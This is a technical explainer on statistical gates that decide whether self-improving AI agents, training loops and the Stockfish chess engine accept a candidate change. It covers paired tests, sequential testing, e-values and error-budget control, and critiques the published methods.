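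These figures come from one simulator. Pairing doesn't help if the correlation is zero, and it makes the comparison less precise if the correlation is negative. Thomas's experiments, in which shared starting weights cut the noise by about 40%, suggest that the method carries over to small changes in the training of language models. It is less promising for prompt edits. Wang notes that fixing the seed works only for exactly the same model, and once a new instruction changes the first few words of an answer, the shared random numbers no longer match up between the two answers. For prompt edits, it is better to average several answers per question. The gate should then compare one average per question, because answering 100 questions five times each still gives a sample of only 100 questions.

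### Two standard deviations and a second seed

Training every candidate many times is impractical for most loops, so some use a noise floor, a minimum gain measured in units of run-to-run noise. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of nine AI agents that edits machine-learning code. Its gate accepts a candidate immediately if it beats the incumbent by more than 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the score when the same code runs with different seeds. If the gain is positive but smaller, the candidate runs again with a second seed, and the gate accepts it only if both runs beat the incumbent.

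A change with no effect passes this test about a third of the time. Suppose the incumbent has one recorded score and the candidate gets two runs, with all three scores drawn from the same bell curve. Both of the candidate's runs beat the incumbent when the incumbent's score is the lowest of the three, which has a probability of 1/3. Immediate acceptances that a second run would have overturned add about one percentage point, for a total of 34%. A greedy gate with a single run would accept 50% of changes with no effect.

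To confirm an improvement, the second run only has to beat the incumbent's score by any margin, and Gao, Fang and Zitnik don't describe rerunning the incumbent. If the incumbent's score was low by chance, the candidate has an unfair advantage in both comparisons. Running the incumbent again alongside the second seed would lower the false acceptance rate to 29%, and knowing its average exactly would lower it to 26%. Even the immediate route is looser than it seems. Because both scores are noisy, their difference has a standard deviation of √2σ, so a worthless change clears 2σ in 7.9% of cases, rather than the 2.3% expected if only one score were noisy.

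A small change to the rule would fix most of this. If the gate required the average of the candidate's two runs to beat the recorded score by 2σ, a worthless change would pass about 5% of the time, but the gate would also reject more small real gains.

The value of σ is also uncertain. The system estimates it from candidates that happened to need a second run, and stops updating the estimate after five pairs of runs. At that point, a 95% interval for the true σ is about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate.

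In one run, the agents tried 75 experiments on the language-model training task from autoresearch and accepted seven improvements. The measured σ was 0.001 bits per byte, the unit of the validation loss. Three of the seven gains were between 0.0004 and 0.0006, well below one σ, and are the most likely to be luck. But these three made up only 9% of the total improvement, and the two largest gains made up 74%. A later run accepted seven more changes in 93 experiments. The paper lists one of these as a recalibration of the starting model's noise floor, which appears to be a new measurement of unchanged code.

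*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) also uses a 2σ threshold but applies it to averages. Its agent tunes the training of spacecraft controllers, relying on single runs during the search. At the end, each leading configuration is run with ten fresh seeds, and its average must beat a baseline, also measured on ten seeds, by at least 2σ. A configuration no better than the baseline would pass less than once in a thousand times, even allowing for the uncertainty in σ.

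The two winning configurations beat the baseline by 15.0σ and 5.2σ, so the threshold hardly mattered. Fresh seeds changed which configuration won in both problems. On a docking task where lower scores are better, the best single run scored 0.33, but its configuration averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds and was replaced by a wider network that averaged 0.38. The audit also undoes each of the agent's edits in turn and remeasures the result. On the docking task, only two edits mattered individually, using more demonstrations and training for longer. On the orbital rendezvous task, four edits made no clear difference individually, but undoing all four together nearly doubled the error, so the audit kept them.

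### SAGE: giving losses more weight

A plain McNemar test treats a win and a loss as equally important. Wang and colleagues argue that breaking something that already works is worse than failing to fix something that doesn't, particularly when an accepted edit is permanent. Their SAGE gate, for edits to an agent's skill document, counts each loss as λ wins, where λ is at least 1. It accepts an edit only under three conditions:

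- w − λl is greater than zero, where w is the number of wins and l the number of losses.
- The wins are statistically reliable at level α, given the extra weight on losses.
- The edit breaks no more than a fraction τ of the validation items that the incumbent solved.

The second condition uses a p-value based on the break-even share of wins. If a share q of the discordant pairs are wins in the long run, an edit gains q and loses λ(1 − q) per discordant pair, so it breaks even at q = λ/(1 + λ), which is 1/2 for λ = 1, 2/3 for λ = 2, and 3/4 for λ = 3. The p-value is the probability of w or more wins in w + l tosses of a coin that lands on "win" with the break-even probability. With λ = 1, this is the exact McNemar test.

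Doubling the weight of a loss makes the gate much stricter. A record of 12 wins and 4 losses has p = 0.038 when λ = 1. When λ = 2, the weighted gain is still positive, at 12 − 8 = 4, but p rises to 0.34. The candidate would need at least 15 wins in 16 discordant pairs to pass at 5%. The cap can be even stricter. The incumbent in the running example solved 70 questions, so a 5% cap would allow at most three losses, however many questions the candidate won.

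Wang and colleagues tested the gate with four language models on five benchmarks, which makes 20 settings. The same optimizer, SkillOpt, proposed the edits for both gates, with equal numbers of proposals and equal token costs. SAGE lowered the regression rate, the share of already solved items that an accepted edit breaks, in 19 settings and tied in the other. It had the higher final score in all 20. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4:

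| Benchmark | Regression rate, greedy | Regression rate, SAGE | Final score, greedy | Final score, SAGE without the test | Final score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 36.5% | 0.0% | 34.15 | 46.58 | 48.78 |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheets) | 16.6% | 0.0% | 47.56 | 50.97 | 51.22 |
| SearchQA (trivia questions) | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.71 | 82.44 | 84.15 |
| OfficeQA (office documents) | 42.8% | 0.0% | 32.93 | 40.48 | 45.12 |
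| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.58 | 69.92 | 72.92 |

SAGE finished 8.73 points higher on average across all 20 settings. Wang and colleagues attribute 6.20 of those points to the paired comparison and 2.53 to the significance test. Pairing alone cannot explain the 6.20 points, because with λ = 1 and no cap, accepting whenever wins exceed losses is exactly the greedy gate. That gain must come from the extra weight on losses, the cap, or both. In this experiment, protecting what the agent could already do therefore improved the score more than requiring statistical significance did.

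The regression rates are weaker evidence than the final scores. An item that the agent solves half the time counts as broken whenever it fails on the second attempt, so a rate of 36.5% probably includes considerable run-to-run noise. The gate also selects edits with few losses, so if the rates come from the same validation items, a rate near zero is largely a result of that selection.

Some of the final scores differ very little between the two gates. On every benchmark except ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4's scores under both gates are multiples of 1/82, which suggests test sets of 82 items. The gain would then be three items on SpreadsheetBench and two on SearchQA, and neither could pass a one-sided McNemar test at 5%, regardless of the number of wins and losses behind it. The gain on LiveMath would be 12 items, which is more convincing. The consistency of the results is stronger evidence, since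 20 improvements in 20 settings would be very unlikely if the two gates were equally good, even though the settings share benchmarks and an optimizer. The paper has no error bars and does not report how many edits each gate accepted.

Wang and colleagues list several limits of SAGE. It needs right-or-wrong scores, and for graded scores they suggest a signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each difference. Because the gate only counts wins and losses, it can miss a small but consistent gain. Users must also tune λ, α and τ on held-out data, which leaves fewer examples for the validation set. The error guarantee covers one comparison between a fixed incumbent and a fixed candidate, but the loop tests successive edits on the same validation items.

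## Can testing stop as soon as the evidence looks decisive?

Stopping as soon as the candidate is clearly ahead saves runs of the candidate, and often of the incumbent, but checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of accepting a candidate that is no better. Suppose the gate in the running example applies the exact 5% test after every discordant pair and accepts the candidate the first time it passes. The candidate is then accepted with 5 wins and no losses, 7 wins and 1 loss, 9 and 2, 10 and 3, or 12 and 4. If the two versions are equally good, the chance of reaching one of these records within 16 discordant pairs is 8.8%, compared with 3.8% for a single test after the 16th pair.

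The rate rises because the gate can accept a candidate during a lucky stretch, before later results offset it. A candidate that wins its first five discordant pairs and loses most of the next eleven would fail a test at the end, but a gate that checks continually would already have accepted it.

In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly the chance of a false positive grows when a test is repeated on accumulating data. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives this overall false positive rate for a two-sided test at the 5% level, with equally spaced looks at the data. It also gives the stricter level per look that brings the overall rate back to 5%.

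| Looks | Chance of a false positive at some look | Level per look for 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | not given |
| 1,000 | 53% | not given |

When there is no real improvement, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. For ten tests on the same growing dataset, the chance is only 19%, because each test shares most of its data with the previous one. But the chance keeps rising with more tests, and someone who can collect data and test forever is certain to find a significant result eventually.

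Pocock illustrates the correction with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last of five looks, 23 of 67 patients had responded to one combination and 31 of 59 to the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. That would be significant in a single test at the 5% level, but five looks require a p-value below 0.0158, and Pocock calls the result "interesting but inconclusive".

This correction requires setting the number of looks in advance. The lecture notes *Early Stopping* explain a more flexible method, alpha-spending, which requires setting only the maximum sample size and a schedule for using up the permitted error. A gate that checks after every question works better with a test designed for such frequent checks.

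### Wald's two thresholds

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two specific hypotheses after every observation. For the running example it works like this:

1. Choose the hypotheses. Under the null, the candidate wins 50% of discordant pairs in the long run. Under the alternative, it wins 62.5%, the share it had with 10 wins and 6 losses.
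2. Start a likelihood ratio at 1. After each win, multiply it by 0.625/0.5 = 1.25, and after each loss by 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. The ratio measures how much more probable the record is under the alternative.
3. Accept the candidate if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, and keep the incumbent if it falls to β/(1 − α). Here α is the permitted rate of false acceptances and β the permitted rate of missing a 62.5% candidate. If both are 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19.
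4. If the ratio is between the thresholds, test another question.

The upper threshold limits false acceptances because any record that reaches it is at least 19 times as probable for a 62.5% candidate as for one exactly as good as the current model. Even if the gate always accepted the 62.5% candidate, it would accept the equally good one at most 1/19 of the time, or 5.3%. The thresholds are slightly approximate because the likelihood ratio moves in jumps and usually overshoots them.

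The ratio is 1.7 after 10 wins and 6 losses, and 4.6 after 12 wins and 4 losses. In both cases the test continues. On average it needs a little under 90 discordant pairs, whichever hypothesis is true, while a fixed-size test with the same two error rates needs about 168. If the versions disagree on 16% of questions, that is roughly 550 questions instead of 1,050. *Early Stopping* notes that no other sequential test with the same error rates has a lower average sample size under either hypothesis. The test takes longest when the candidate's true share of wins lies between the two hypotheses, averaging around 145 pairs at 56%, and a single test can by chance run well past the fixed size.

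### Half a million games for one patch

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, accepts code changes this way. Its testing system, Fishtest, uses volunteers' computers to play the patched engine against the current one. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a generalized version of Wald's test, which estimates unknown quantities such as the draw rate from the games. The paper states the hypotheses in normalized Elo, a measure of playing strength that accounts for the noise in each game, so the expected length of a test depends only on the two hypotheses.

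According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a patch must pass a test with 10 seconds per player and 0.1 seconds added per move, then one with 60 seconds and 0.6 seconds added. A maintainer then reviews the code before merging it. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the hypotheses as gains of 0 and 2 in the short test, and 0.5 and 2.5 in the long one. Fishtest sets both error rates to 5% and tracks the logarithm of the ratio, so its thresholds are −2.94 and 2.94, the logarithms of 1/19 and 19. Commit records from August 2026 show the same settings still in use.

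These settings are strict. If a patch has the same normalized gain at both speeds, the usual approximation for Wald's test gives these chances of passing:

| True gain (normalized Elo) | Short test | Long test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |

The short test takes about 160,000 games on average when the true gain is 0 or 2, and about 260,000 when it is 1. A fixed-size test with the same error rates would always take about 327,000.

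One patch from February 2026 changed how readily the engine skips unpromising lines of play. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) shows that the patch passed the short test after 89,472 games, with 23,291 wins, 22,895 losses and the rest draws, and the long test after 95,880 games. Fishtest scores games in pairs, in which the engines play the same opening once with each colour. Scored this way, the patch led by 2.6 standard errors in the short test. The lead would have been only 1.8 standard errors if the games had been treated as independent, so pairing roughly halved the number of games needed.

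The measured gain at the end of the short test was about 3 normalized Elo, which is probably too high. A test that stops when the candidate is far enough ahead tends to stop when chance has pushed the measured gain above the true gain, so the estimate can be too high even when the decision to accept is valid.

Small gains can take a very large amount of data to confirm. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026) records an August 2026 patch that fetched some data from memory slightly earlier and needed 480,448 games to pass the short test. Spot checks had found it about 1% faster on one type of processor and no faster on another. A chess engine can always play more games, but few AI agents have a validation set anywhere near that size.

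The result also depends on testing the right code against the right hypotheses. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) explains that the maintainers reverted a change in May 2026 because the two tests cited for it had used different versions of the code. The merged version had passed only a long test meant to rule out a loss of strength, but a change that substantial should have had to show a gain.

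The Stockfish project reported in September 2026 that version 19 was up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18. The procedure is therefore compatible with steady progress through tiny gains, although there is no version developed under a looser acceptance rule to compare with.

### Betting on the candidate

A newer approach treats the test as a series of bets. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction λ of it on the candidate before each discordant pair. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ and a loss by 1 − λ. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. The wealth is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the candidate is no better.

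ZayxShawn's PACE uses this rule with λ = 0.5. Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 25.6, above the threshold of 20. A record of 10 wins and 6 losses leaves it at 0.9, slightly below where it started. With 12 wins and 4 losses, it ends at 1.5¹² × 0.5⁴, or 8.1, and the gate does not accept unless the wealth passed 20 along the way. The fixed-size test would accept the same record. After 4 losses, the betting gate needs 15 wins in total, a stricter requirement that allows testing to stop at any time.

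The error bound comes from Ville's inequality, named after the French mathematician Jean Ville, and the proof is short.

1. If the candidate is no better, its probability p of winning the next discordant pair is at most 1/2, whatever has happened so far. The average multiplier is p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)(1 − λ) = 1 + λ(2p − 1), which is at most 1. The average wealth therefore never rises above its starting value of 1.
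2. Now suppose the gate stops betting once its wealth reaches 1/α and keeps what it has. Not betting multiplies wealth by exactly 1, so the average after any number of pairs, n, is still at most 1.
3. Let q be the probability that the wealth has reached 1/α within n pairs. In those cases it is at least 1/α, and in all others it is at least 0, so the average is at least q/α. Since the average is at most 1, q is at most α.
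4. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever accepting the candidate is also at most α.

Nobody has to decide in advance how many questions to use or when to check the results. The proof requires each stake to be set before the answer is known, and it requires an equally good candidate to have at most a 50% chance of winning the next pair, whatever the earlier results. Asking the questions in random order helps meet the second condition, but putting those that favour the candidate first would break the guarantee.

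The betting rule is closely related to Wald's test. With λ = 0.25, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.25 and a loss multiplies it by 0.75, the same factors as in the likelihood ratio for a candidate that wins 62.5% of the discordant pairs. In general, a stake of λ corresponds to an alternative in which the candidate wins a share (1 + λ)/2 of these pairs, so PACE's stake of 0.5 suits a candidate that wins 75% of them. Unlike Wald's test, PACE has no lower threshold, so it rejects a candidate only when the questions run out.

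### When the stake is too large

A large stake builds wealth quickly when the candidate is excellent, but it can keep the gate from accepting a candidate that is only modestly better than the incumbent. If the candidate wins a share p of discordant pairs, the logarithm of the wealth changes on average by p ln(1 + λ) + (1 − p) ln(1 − λ) per pair. With a stake of λ = 0.5, this is positive only if p is above ln 2/ln 3, or about 63.1%. The candidate in the running example wins 62.5%, so the wealth shrinks towards zero in the long run even though the candidate is better than the incumbent.

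The gate can still accept such a candidate, because the wealth only has to reach 20 once and its swings are large compared with its slow decline. With unlimited questions, the gate would eventually accept about 86% of candidates that win 62.5% of the time, but only about one in seven of those that win 55%.

With λ = 0.25, the 62.5% candidate's log wealth grows by 0.0316 per pair. Reaching ln 20, or 3.0, then takes roughly 95 discordant pairs on average, or about 600 questions if the versions disagree on 16% of them. The smaller stake is much worse when data are scarce, as these approximate chances of accepting the 62.5% candidate show:

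| Discordant pairs available | Betting, λ = 0.5 | Betting, λ = 0.25 | One exact test at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12% | 0.6% | 22% |
| 100 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 200 | 62% | 91% | 97% |

If the number of questions is fixed and nobody needs an early answer, one test at the end is more likely than betting to detect the improvement. Betting is worthwhile when the test can stop early for a clear winner, or when the gate can keep collecting questions until the result is clear.

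The stake can also change as results come in. Long-run growth is fastest at λ = 2p − 1, and the gate can estimate the unknown p from the pairs so far to set the next stake. The proof still holds because each stake depends only on earlier results. Another option is to split the starting wealth equally between a bettor who always stakes 0.5 and one who always stakes 0.25. Their combined wealth still averages at most 1 for a candidate that is no better, so the gate can accept when the total reaches 20. In the worst case, the bettor staking 0.25 must reach 20 alone, which means multiplying its starting money by 40 instead of 20. This takes about 22 extra discordant pairs for the 62.5% candidate.

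### PACE with one real improvement to find

In ZayxShawn's experiment with no large gain available, PACE rarely accepted noise, but a gate that rejected everything would have done just as well. The controlled experiment tests whether PACE also accepts a real improvement. ZayxShawn added one deliberately harmful instruction to the agent's prompt, which the proposer could remove to get a large gain. The proposer's other edits were ordinary, noisy proposals. The task, the 40-problem validation set and the audit stayed the same, but ZayxShawn used only the two larger agents and ran five seeds.

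| Agent | Gate | Changes accepted per run | Labelled false | Labelled harmful | Gain in audited accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 ± 3 |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 ± 4 |
| 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 ± 30 |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 ± 4 |

In every run, PACE accepted the planted improvement and nothing else. With no false acceptances among the ten across both models, the true share of false acceptances could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The smaller model gained as much under the greedy gate, so PACE's only benefit there was avoiding useless changes. ZayxShawn treats PACE's 20-point advantage on the larger model as within the noise between seeds and emphasizes the lower spread instead. A paired test with a fixed number of problems made the same decisions as PACE for both models,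 so these results support paired statistical testing in general more than betting in particular.

Betting's own advantage should be that it needs fewer evaluations. PACE used about 18% fewer than the greedy gate. For the smaller model, for example, it used 1,712 paired problems instead of 2,080. ZayxShawn attributes this to stopping early, but the published algorithm stops early only when it accepts a candidate. One acceptance can save at most 32 of the 40 problems, or 160 over five runs, so part of the 368 saved must come from something else. For instance, the program may also drop candidates that can no longer reach 20.

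ZayxShawn then varied α from 0.01 to 0.10 and the validation set from 20 to 80 problems, using the smaller model and three seeds. PACE found the planted improvement at every setting and made no false acceptances, while 33% to 53% of the greedy gate's acceptances were false. A gate that divided its permitted error among candidates missed the improvement entirely at α = 0.01. But this was an easy test for PACE because the planted gain was so large. Removing the bad instruction adds about 11 correct answers even on 20 problems, and eight straight wins are enough for acceptance at the 5% level.

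PACE has more trouble detecting smaller gains. At its default settings, wealth cannot reach 20 unless wins exceed losses by at least eight. On 40 problems, each used once, that is a lead of 20 percentage points. When ZayxShawn replaced the harmful instruction with a milder one, the available gain fell to about 18 points. PACE gained 14 points on average, about what it would gain if it missed the improvement in one run out of five. The greedy gate gained the full 18, although 17% of the changes it accepted were harmful. ZayxShawn therefore advises against using PACE where real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a bad change.

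PACE's 5% guarantee applies to each candidate, not to the whole run. ZayxShawn considers a correction for the whole run unnecessary and too conservative. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) takes the opposite position and describes a paired sequential gate that gives each new edit a smaller share of a single error budget. This limits the chance of even one false acceptance, however many edits are tested, but later edits need stronger evidence to pass.

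## What happens to the error rate when many candidates are tested?

Testing each candidate at the 5% level limits the chance of error in each test, but the chance of at least one error grows with the number of tests. If a gate tests 20 useless candidates independently at this level, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 useless candidates, the chance is 99%. This happens even though each test works as intended, with the gate accepting on average 1 of the 20 candidates or 5 of the 100.

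The significance level controls the error rate of each test, so a long loop is likely to produce some false acceptances. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false acceptance in a run. If a gate holds it at 5%, at least 19 runs in 20 will contain no false acceptance, however many candidates the proposer submits. The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted candidates that are false acceptances, counting a run that accepts nothing as zero. Under a 5% limit on this rate, a run with 40 acceptances may contain about two false ones.

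Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are real improvements and the gate has a 50% chance of detecting each. With a 5% error rate per test, it accepts about 10 of the improvements and 4 of the other 80 candidates. More than a quarter of the accepted changes are false acceptances, and the chance of at least one false acceptance is 98%. If no candidate is better than the incumbent, every acceptance is false, so the false discovery rate and the familywise error rate are equal.

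### Dividing an error budget

A gate can control the familywise error rate by dividing the permitted rate among the tests. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances of each error, whether or not the errors are independent. If the significance levels of all the tests add up to 10%, the familywise error rate is at most 10%.

The simplest division, called the Bonferroni correction, gives every test an equal share of the budget. With a budget of 0.10 and 30 rounds, each candidate needs a p-value of at most 0.0033. In the running example, where the two versions differ on 16 questions, the candidate now needs 14 wins (p = 0.002), since 12 wins give a p-value of 0.038 and 13 give 0.011. A candidate that wins 62.5% of such questions in the long run would get at least 14 wins only 3% of the time, compared with 22% for at least 12.

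Harmonic shares give early candidates more of the error budget. Round t gets a level of δ/(t × H), where δ is the whole budget, T is the number of rounds and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T. Over 30 rounds H is about 4.0, so with a budget of 0.10 the first test has a level of 0.025 and the last has 0.0008. Both equal and harmonic shares require the operator to set the number of rounds in advance. For a run of unknown length, the gate can use shares of 6δ/(π²t²), which add up to δ because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6.

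The table shows how many wins out of 16 a candidate needs under each division of a 0.10 budget.

| Round | Equal shares, 30 rounds | Harmonic shares, 30 rounds | Shares of 6/(π²t²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 10 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| 20 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| 30 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

From round 64 onward, the level in the last column is below 1 in 65,536, so even 16 wins out of 16 would not be significant. Some of the budget always remains, but replacing the model in these rounds requires more than 16 discordant pairs.

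Programs that improved themselves by hill-climbing already faced this problem in the 1990s. *COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) describes a system that learns rules to guide a planning program. A new rule can shorten the search for a plan, but finding and applying the rule also takes time, so the system needs evidence of a net benefit. *PALO* (Greiner, 1996) gives a guarantee for the whole climb. With high probability, the version the algorithm returns is essentially a local optimum, meaning that no single available change would help much. *Learning Effective Performance Systems* (Greiner) lists uses such as ordering the rules in a rule base and choosing landmarks for robot navigation. A hill-climber doesn't know in advance how many steps it will take, so this kind of guarantee requires dividing the error budget among the tests in shares that never add up to more than the budget, however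 many tests are run.

### Letting acceptances earn budget back

With a fixed budget, each test leaves less for later ones, even if every acceptance so far was sound. Alpha-investing lets acceptances earn some of the budget back. Zhou, Foster and colleagues (2006), in *Streamwise Feature Selection*, use it to add variables to a statistical model one at a time, when there may be too many to list beforehand. The procedure is short:

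1. Start with a wealth w of 0.5.
2. Test candidate number i at the level w/(2i), and subtract that level from the wealth.
3. If the p-value is below the level, accept the candidate and add 0.5 to the wealth.
4. Move on to the next candidate.

The gate tests the first candidate at a very lenient level of 0.25. If it rejects the first nine, the wealth falls to 0.093 and the level for the tenth is 0.0046, which requires 14 wins out of 16 in the running example. If the tenth passes, the wealth rises to 0.588 and the level for the eleventh is 0.027, which requires 13 wins. If the tenth fails, the level for the eleventh is 0.0040. A smaller starting wealth and smaller rewards make the control stricter.

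Zhou and colleagues compared alpha-investing with a penalty that works much like equal shares. Their simulated data had 100 observations and four useful variables, all among the first 1,000 candidates. With 1,000 candidates in total, the prediction error was 0.33 for the penalty and 0.42 for alpha-investing. With a million candidates, the penalty's error rose to 0.97 because it missed, on average, one of the four useful variables. Alpha-investing's error rose only to 0.45, although it selected 0.9 useless variables per run, compared with 0.4 for the penalty.

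The error of alpha-investing depends on the order of the candidates. When the useful variables came last among 1,000, the error was 0.71, because the method had used up most of its wealth by then. Improvement loops often find their largest gains early, which suits alpha-investing, but a proposer that starts with a few obvious fixes also makes the gate more lenient towards everything that follows.

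### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies familywise control to systems that modify themselves. Its Statistical Gödel Machine is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Systems that learn from noisy data cannot produce such proofs, so the statistical version requires a test result instead.

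Most of the experiments test changes to training settings by comparing whole training runs. For each random seed, the system trains both the incumbent and the candidate and records the difference in their scores. Every candidate first goes through a low-compute screening, which uses 4 to 6 seeds and short training on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. If the average gain is large enough, the system runs a confirmation with 12 to 30 new seeds and longer training. The gate accepts the candidate if a lower confidence bound on the gain, from Hoeffding's inequality or the empirical Bernstein bound, is above zero, or if an e-value is large enough. The error budget is usually 0.10.

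Plain harmonic spending sets the level by the round number, even if most rounds never get past screening. Wu and colleagues set it by the number of confirmations so far, so the k-th confirmation gets δ/(k × H). Screening then uses none of the budget, which is legitimate because screening uses separate seeds and cannot lead directly to an acceptance. In a six-round run whose first confirmation comes in round 3, that confirmation gets a level of 0.041 instead of 0.014.

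The runs comparing the two schedules added an artificial 4 points to each candidate's accuracy at confirmation. The run with the new schedule accepted a candidate in round 1, while the run with plain harmonic spending tested candidates for confirmation in rounds 3 to 6 and accepted none. This is weak evidence for the new schedule, because both schedules set the same significance level in round 1 and the successful candidate just reached confirmation earlier. A better argument is that the k-th confirmation cannot come before round k, so the new schedule never gives it a lower level than plain harmonic spending would.

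The main test used real changes to the training settings for CIFAR-100. The first five candidates gained at most 0.25 points. The sixth, which changed the weight decay and the averaging of the network's weights, raised accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% over 30 seeds. The gate accepted the sixth candidate and rejected the remaining four.

In those last four rounds, the table lists the incumbent's accuracy as 57.45%, although that model scored 61.56% when it was accepted. Wu and colleagues do not explain the drop. Shorter training during screening could account for it, but the original incumbent scored 56.05% in both the six-seed and the 30-seed comparisons. If that score came from short runs and the 61.56% from long ones, most of the reported gain would be due to longer training, and the like-for-like gain would be only 1.4 points. The procedure as described should rule out such a mismatch, because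 it trains both versions for each seed.

On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, one candidate reduced mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, and scored 2.9 points higher than the incumbent in screening, with 4 seeds and 50 passes through the data. In confirmation, with 12 seeds and 120 passes, it scored 72.62%, 4.0 points below the incumbent's 76.65%, and the gate rejected it. A greedy gate relying on the screening result would have accepted it. Luck may not fully explain the reversal. Mixup tends to help in long training runs, so reducing it could improve accuracy after 50 passes and lower it after 120. If so, the longer training may have mattered as much as the extra seeds.

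The reported confidence bounds are hard to interpret. For the ImageNet-100 candidate, the lower bound of −1.91 is above the measured difference of −4.03 points, which is impossible for a lower bound on that difference. The figure would match Hoeffding's bound if the program caps each seed's difference at half a point and then rescales it to run from −1 to 1. The lower bound of +0.31 for the accepted CIFAR-100 candidate must also be based on a narrower range than accuracy allows, because if differences could run from −100 to 100 points, 30 seeds would require a gain of 39 points even at the 10% level. Capping makes the test more sensitive, but the test could then pass a candidate that gains a little on most seeds and loses heavily on a few.

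### When evidence carries over to the next candidate

The default test in the Statistical Gödel Machine uses e-values. By the accompanying theorem, the probability of ever accepting a candidate that is no better is at most δ. As in PACE, the wealth starts at 1, and with a budget of 0.10 the gate accepts a candidate once the wealth reaches 10. PACE resets the wealth for each new candidate, whereas Wu and colleagues' published algorithm sets it to 1 only at the start of the run and carries it from one candidate to the next.

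When wealth carries over from one candidate to the next, a bad candidate can be accepted because of evidence for an earlier, good one. Each seed multiplies the wealth by 1 + X, where X is the candidate's gain as a fraction of the largest possible difference. Suppose a good candidate gains 0.1 on each of 30 seeds. The wealth rises to 1.1³⁰, or 17.4, which is above the threshold of 10, so the gate accepts the candidate. The next candidate loses 0.01 on each of its 30 seeds, which multiplies the wealth by 0.99³⁰, or 0.74. The wealth falls only to 12.9, so the gate accepts this candidate too, although it did worse on every seed.

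The theorem is therefore false as stated. Its proof requires that the average wealth never rises, which holds only while every candidate so far has been no better than the incumbent. A run with no real improvement does have at most a 10% chance of accepting any candidate, but this guarantee ends once a candidate is better than the incumbent.

Carrying wealth over can also make it harder for a good candidate to pass, because it must first make up the wealth lost on earlier poor candidates. The experiments stake the whole wealth on each seed, so a single maximum loss would reduce it to zero and no later candidate could pass the e-value test.

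The remedy is to reset the wealth to 1 for each candidate and accept the k-th one only if its own wealth reaches 1/δₖ, where the shares δₖ sum to at most δ. The flaw may not have affected the reported decisions, because the result tables give lower bounds and a second version of the algorithm, in the appendix, accepts a candidate only on the basis of such a bound.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* builds on this gate, but its system, SEA, gives the k-th test its own level of δ/(3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)), which works for an unlimited stream of edits. These levels eventually shrink more slowly than 6δ/(π²t²), and the 1,000th test gets about ten times as much. The constant 3.39 keeps the levels from adding up to more than δ. With 2 in its place, they would add up to 1.69δ, so an error budget of 10% would really be 17%.

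If the evidence is insufficient, SEA keeps the old version, possibly indefinitely. It still saves the best solution that any tested version has produced for a task, so it can reject a change to the agent without losing a good solution. The paper does not prove that the familywise guarantee holds when the system generates its own proposals and each accepted edit changes the data. The live software-repair experiments did not use this gate because it took too long to run.

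### TRUST: a limit on the share of bad changes

Gao and colleagues' gate, TRUST, instead limits the false evolution rate, the expected share of accepted candidates that are worse than the incumbent by at least a tolerance ε. Unlike the false discovery rate, this measure does not count useless or slightly harmful candidates as errors. In their main experiments, ε is 10 percentage points and the limit, q, is 30%.

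The gate starts with a budget B of q and sets the level for round t as

α = ρ × B × (R + 1),

up to a fixed maximum. Here B is the remaining budget, R is the number of candidates accepted so far, and ρ is the fraction of the remaining budget to spend in this round. After setting the level, the gate subtracts only α/(R + 1) from the budget. Each acceptance thus makes later tests more lenient without increasing their cost.

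If the run has 30 rounds and the gate always spends an equal share of what is left, it spends 0.01 per round. Before the first acceptance the level is 0.01, so the e-value must reach 100. After one acceptance the level is 0.02 and the e-value must reach 50, and after two it must reach 33.

The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. If a candidate is unacceptably bad, its e-value averages at most 1, so the chance that it reaches 1/α is at most α.
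2. If the gate accepts such a candidate after R earlier acceptances, the run ends with at least R + 1 acceptances. This mistake therefore adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of bad changes.
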